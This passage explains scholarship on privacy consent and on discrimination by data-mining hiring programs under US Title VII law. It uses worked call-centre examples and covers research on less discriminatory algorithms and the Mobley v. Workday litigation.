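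Barocas and Nissenbaum draw on the philosophers Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill, who treat consent as a limited waiver of rights that people already have. Someone who agrees to take one experimental drug has not agreed to take others. The consent form for a drug trial only has to describe how the trial departs from what patients normally expect, so it can be short. Privacy policies have to describe everything because customers have few established rights for the policy to modify. Barocas and Nissenbaum want society to work out those rights and obligations first, and to decide which practices a company may propose to its customers at all.

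They argue that consent and anonymity still have a role in protecting privacy, but should never have been relied on alone. Because these procedures are only a means of protecting privacy, their weakness does not show that privacy must give way to big data. Improving anonymisation and notices is worthwhile, they say, but not enough, because Target's method would get around even perfect versions of both.

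The comparison with medicine is persuasive about what is missing but less helpful about how to provide it. Doctors and patients broadly agree that medicine is for the patient's health, so an ethics board can judge a trial by that purpose. Target's purpose is to sell things. A board might well object to the disguised coupons, but its members could reasonably disagree about whether a discount on diapers benefits a woman enough to justify working out that she is pregnant. Barocas and Nissenbaum don't say who would sit on the board or what power it would have over a retailer.

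In *Privacy Dependencies* (2020), Barocas and Karen Levy, a scholar of law and technology, developed the tyranny of the minority into a more general account of how one person's privacy depends on other people, whether through social ties, similarity or difference. A man's genetic test can reveal something about his brother because they are related. Target's score relied on similarity, since it compared shoppers with women they had never met. The pregnant woman who doesn't contest her flag stands out by her difference from those who do. Barocas and Levy argue that these dependencies raise different moral concerns and need different legal responses. The man can talk to his brother before he takes the test, but a woman joining the registry can't consult the 10,800 strangers whom her due date will help to expose.

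## Data-driven hiring and US employment discrimination law

An applicant can lose a job because an employer guesses wrongly about them, a more serious harm than a shop wasting a coupon on someone it wrongly guesses is pregnant. In the US, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, Barocas and Selbst concluded that Title VII would probably permit much of what worried them about hiring by data mining. An employer can defend a practice by showing that it predicts how people will do in the job, and data mining is designed to make predictions.

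The article almost certainly grew out of the dissertation. Barocas and Andrew Selbst, an electrical engineer who had become a lawyer, posted a draft in August 2014, the year Barocas finished at NYU, and published the final version in 2016. Its first part, "How Data Mining Discriminates", has the same title as the dissertation chapter that Barocas and Nissenbaum cited. Barocas and Selbst also cite the workshop paper on data mining's critics, and they thank Nissenbaum and the Information Law Institute for the environment in which they began collaborating. None of this shows how much of the chapter is in the article, and the analysis of Title VII probably owes more to Selbst. While the article was awaiting publication, Barocas and Selbst presented its argument to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII.

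### Five ways a hiring program can discriminate

An employer who wants a program to find good employees must first define "good" by something in its records, and this choice of target variable can favour one group. Suppose a call centre's employees with young children sell as much per hour as anyone else but leave sooner because the shifts keep changing. A program that predicts who will stay a year will rank applicants with young children low, while one that predicts sales will not. Most of the applicants ranked low may be women, even though neither definition is a statistical error.

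The training data can also carry prejudice, as happened at St George's Hospital Medical School in London. Geoffrey Franglen, who worked there, wrote a program to do the first screening of applicants and adjusted it until its gradings had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's. The panel had been marking down women and people with non-European-sounding names, so the program did too. In December 1986 two senior lecturers told the Commission for Racial Equality that the program was unfair to these applicants. The school may have refused interviews to as many as 60 of its 2,000 applicants each year purely because of their sex or racial origin, according to a 1988 *British Medical Journal* article reproduced in the AI Incident Database.

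Removing such prejudice from old records is difficult. Barocas points out in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate* that rejected and accepted candidates may differ in more than race or sex, so the school could not simply reverse every rejection of a woman. It would need to know how each person would have done under fair treatment, and nobody recorded that.

Prejudice may also come from the public. In *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery* (2013), Latanya Sweeney searched for 2,184 names on two websites and recorded the ads that appeared. On one site, a background-check company's ads suggested an arrest record 60% of the time for names given mostly to Black babies, compared with 48% for names given mostly to white babies. An employer looking up an applicant could easily have seen such an ad. The company told Sweeney it had supplied the same ad texts for both groups. Google's software may have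 learned from users who clicked on arrest ads more often when the name sounded Black, but Sweeney could not confirm this.

Even accurate records can misrepresent a group, as Street Bump's could have misrepresented poor districts. Suppose Black and white employees at the call centre both make mistakes on 5% of calls, but managers listen to 200 calls by Black employees and 100 by white employees. The managers will record about ten mistakes by Black employees and five by white employees.

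Barocas and Selbst use the term "feature selection" for the choice of what to record about each applicant. Many employers rely on the reputation of an applicant's university, which is easy to look up. If 40 of 100 capable white applicants and 10 of 100 capable Black applicants went to a prestigious university, an employer who interviews only those graduates overlooks 60 capable white applicants and 90 capable Black applicants. The employer could find more of them by testing everyone's skills, but that costs money. In his slides, Barocas asks whether this expense can justify assessing some populations less accurately than others.

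The fourth mechanism is the use of proxies, like the mathematics degree at the bank, which would still carry information about sex if the bank deleted its record of each applicant's sex. Computer scientists call this redundant encoding. Suppose half the applicants are women, and three recorded traits are each three times as common among women as among men. An applicant with one of these traits has a 75% chance of being a woman. If the traits occur independently within each sex, an applicant with all three has a 96% chance, since the odds are 27 to 1. If past managers underrated women, all three traits will correlate with poor ratings, and the program will mark applicants down for them even if it never infers anyone's sex.

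Deleting the three traits as well may remove information that the employer legitimately needs. Barocas sees no obvious way to decide how closely a trait must correlate with sex or race to be worrying, or how relevant it must be to the job before an employer may use it anyway.

Finally, an employer who wants to exclude a group can do any of this deliberately and present the result as objective. Barocas and Selbst call this masking. Croll's lender, who inferred people's race from their music, is an example.

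### A disparate impact case

Suppose 200 white and 100 Black people apply to the call centre. Its program predicts who will stay at least a year, partly from how far they live from the office, and the company uses these predictions to hire 100 of the white applicants and 30 of the Black ones. If the program had used race as an input, this would be disparate treatment, even if the company had no hostility towards Black applicants. Because the company left race out, the rejected Black applicants have to rely on disparate impact, unless the company was masking an intention to exclude them. The Supreme Court recognised this kind of claim in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), where a power company had required diplomas and test scores that had little to do with the jobs.

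The applicants first have to show the disparity. The company hired 50% of one group and 30% of the other, a ratio of 0.6. Under the EEOC's four-fifths guideline, a ratio below 0.8 usually counts as evidence of adverse impact. Raghavan and Kim (2026), in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, stress that the guideline is a crude test and not a legal rule for establishing discrimination. Hiring 5 of 10 people from one group and 3 of 10 from another also gives 0.6, but this could easily be chance. With 10,000 applicants in each group, rates of 50% and 41% would pass, though the second group would get 900 fewer jobs. At the call centre, chance would produce a gap as large as the observed one only about once in a thousand times, so the applicants have a strong case so far.

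The company can then argue that the program is job-related and a business necessity. It tests the program on its past employees and finds that 70% of those the program would have chosen stayed a year, compared with 44% of the rest. Under the EEOC's Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, a statistical link between a test and later job performance can count as validation. A program that mines records for whatever predicts staying will nearly always show such a link. The applicants could still win by showing that the correlation is spurious, but they would need the company's data and someone able to analyse it.

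If the defence succeeds, the applicants can propose a less discriminatory alternative that would serve the company as well. Suppose they show that without the distance column the program would have chosen 90 white and 40 Black applicants, which raises the ratio to 0.89. Of these 130 people, 86 would stay a year, compared with 91 of the original 130. If each early departure costs $5,000, the five extra departures would cost the company $25,000. A court that requires the alternative to perform equally well will probably side with the company.

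The company could instead keep its program and adjust the results by race, but this also has legal risks. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had thrown out a promotion exam for firefighters because the results differed by race. Barocas and Selbst thought that corrections made after the data mining could face similar challenges.

### Are existing laws stronger than this?

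Pauline Kim, an employment law scholar, thinks courts could do more with Title VII as it stands. The statute forbids employers to "limit, segregate, or classify" people in ways that deprive them of opportunities because of race or sex. Kim argues that this directly prohibits what she calls classification bias, the use of a sorting scheme that worsens disadvantages along those lines. On her reading, an employer could not defend its model by pointing to a correlation alone. It would have to show that the model is statistically valid and meaningful for the job, and that flaws in the data do not explain the disparity.

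This would help a lot when managers' ratings are prejudiced, because the employer would have to investigate them. It would help less if people with long commutes do leave sooner. Courts would also have to accept it. In *Griggs* the Supreme Court based disparate impact on the same clause, and in 1991 Congress wrote the business necessity defence into Title VII.

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) argue in *Discrimination In The Age Of Algorithms* that discrimination can be easier to prove in an algorithm than in a human decision, contrary to what pessimism about algorithms tends to imply. A manager who rejects a Black applicant can give a respectable reason and may even believe it, which makes discrimination very hard to prove. An investigator can examine a program's training data and target variable, then change an application and see whether the score changes. Kleinberg and colleagues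 add that these advantages depend on legal requirements to keep records and open them to inspection.

They are right that a program can be easier to examine than a manager. The St George's case supports them, since the panel's prejudice became much easier to demonstrate once a program had copied it. But being able to examine a program mostly helps to prove what happened. In the call centre case, everyone may agree on how the program works and still disagree about whether the company is allowed to use it.

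### Searching for a fairer program

The weakest part of the call centre's defence may be its claim that nothing less discriminatory works as well. Two programs can be equally accurate but choose different people, which researchers call model multiplicity. Kim, Barocas and three colleagues argue in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) that companies should therefore look for less discriminatory alternatives before using a program, instead of leaving the search to rejected applicants.

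*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) examines how far such a search can go. It measures a program's usefulness as the share of suitable people selected minus the share of unsuitable people selected, with the second share weighted by how harmful it is to select an unsuitable person. Suppose that 120 of the white applicants and 45 of the Black applicants to the call centre would stay a year, and that the weight is 1. A perfect program would select exactly those 165 people and score 1, but it would select 60% of the white applicants and 45% of the Black applicants. To equalise the rates, the company could add 15 Black applicants who would leave early. These are 11% of the 135 early leavers, so the score would fall to 0.89.

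The call centre's actual program is much less accurate. It picks 91 of the 165 who would stay and 39 of the 135 who would leave, for a score of about 0.26. A theorem in the paper shows that whenever the original program scores 0.89 or lower, some rule with equal hiring rates scores at least as well. The company therefore cannot argue that equal hiring rates would necessarily make its hiring less accurate. But the theorem doesn't give the company a usable program, because the proof relies on knowing in advance who will stay.

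Laufer and colleagues also proved that deciding whether a less discriminatory program exists is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. But a company with full information can efficiently find a program that is very close to the best. In an experiment on census data, the researchers retrained a program up to 100 times on random samples of the same records and kept the version with the smallest disparity. On average, this reduced the disparity in records set aside for testing without making the program less useful.

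They warn against judging an applicant's proposed alternative only by past data. With hindsight, somebody could write a rule that selects every successful person in the old records and equal shares of each group among the new applicants, but it would be useless for anyone else. They therefore define a less discriminatory algorithm as one that a court can reasonably expect to be at least as accurate in future, with a significantly smaller disparity.

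Companies had complained that a search for less discriminatory models could go on forever. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for showing that further retraining is unlikely to be worth its cost. In tests on credit and housing data, each additional model after about the 60th reduced disparity by only hundredths of a percent. Results could differ for hiring data, but a company would struggle to claim that training 60 models is an impossible burden.

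This research weakens the prediction that employers will usually win, but it addresses only part of the problem. Laufer and colleagues deliberately take the training data and target variable as given. If the call centre's managers had driven Black employees out, any equally accurate program the search found would still predict the results of that treatment. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* similarly warns that finding a better version should not excuse a program that nobody should be using.

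### Enforcement since 2025 and *Mobley v. Workday*

The federal government has stopped supporting disparate-impact claims. On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed an order making it US policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible", according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). The EEOC then told its staff to close all pending charges based solely on disparate impact by 30 September 2025, according to Franczek's *EEOC to Close All Pending Disparate Impact Investigations by September 30, 2025* (2025). Workers got letters giving them 90 days to sue on their own. Colosimo's *EEOC Revises National Enforcement Plan* (2026) describes a June 2026 plan that gives priority to intentional discrimination instead.

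An executive order cannot repeal Title VII, so private lawsuits continue. But rejected applicants know only about their own rejection, while the EEOC could demand an employer's records on every applicant. The EEOC's withdrawal therefore matters most in cases where nobody intended to discriminate.

The agency also wants to rescind the Uniform Guidelines, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review by October 2026. According to the law firm Ogletree, the EEOC had projected final action for November and an effective date in January 2027, but had not yet issued a rule. Rescission could leave employers less certain how to defend themselves, since the guidelines explain how to validate a test. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, defends disparate impact in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair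 Employment in the Digital Age* as one of the few tools available against automated screening. Burrows thinks any screening device should be judged by whether it measures what the job requires. That standard is stricter than prediction, because living nearby may predict which employees stay but has nothing to do with answering a telephone.

The most prominent private case is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in 2023 after employers using its hiring platform rejected him more than 100 times. The EEOC supported Mobley earlier in the case, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. In May 2025 the court provisionally let other applicants join the age claim, which falls under a different statute from Title VII. Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims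 Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports that the court refused to dismiss claims under California law in June 2026.

More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, and the plaintiffs now want to represent nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to refuse these classes and break up the age group, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday says that employers make the hiring decisions and choose which features to switch on, and that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the people who joined. It also says that applicants reported the same rejections and silences from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. This comparison is limited because almost everyone who applies for many jobs gets rejections. The court would need to know whether older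 applicants did relatively worse where the features were on.

Answering that requires people's ages, and Workday says the data the plaintiffs obtained do not include them. Kleinberg and colleagues hope that programs will make discrimination easier to detect, but this depends on having such records. Barocas warned the OECD in 2012 that nobody can correct hidden discrimination without them. Judge Rita Lin will hear both motions, which concern who may sue together, on 9 March 2027. The court has therefore not yet considered whether the software predicts anything about job performance, the defence that Barocas and Selbst expected to succeed.
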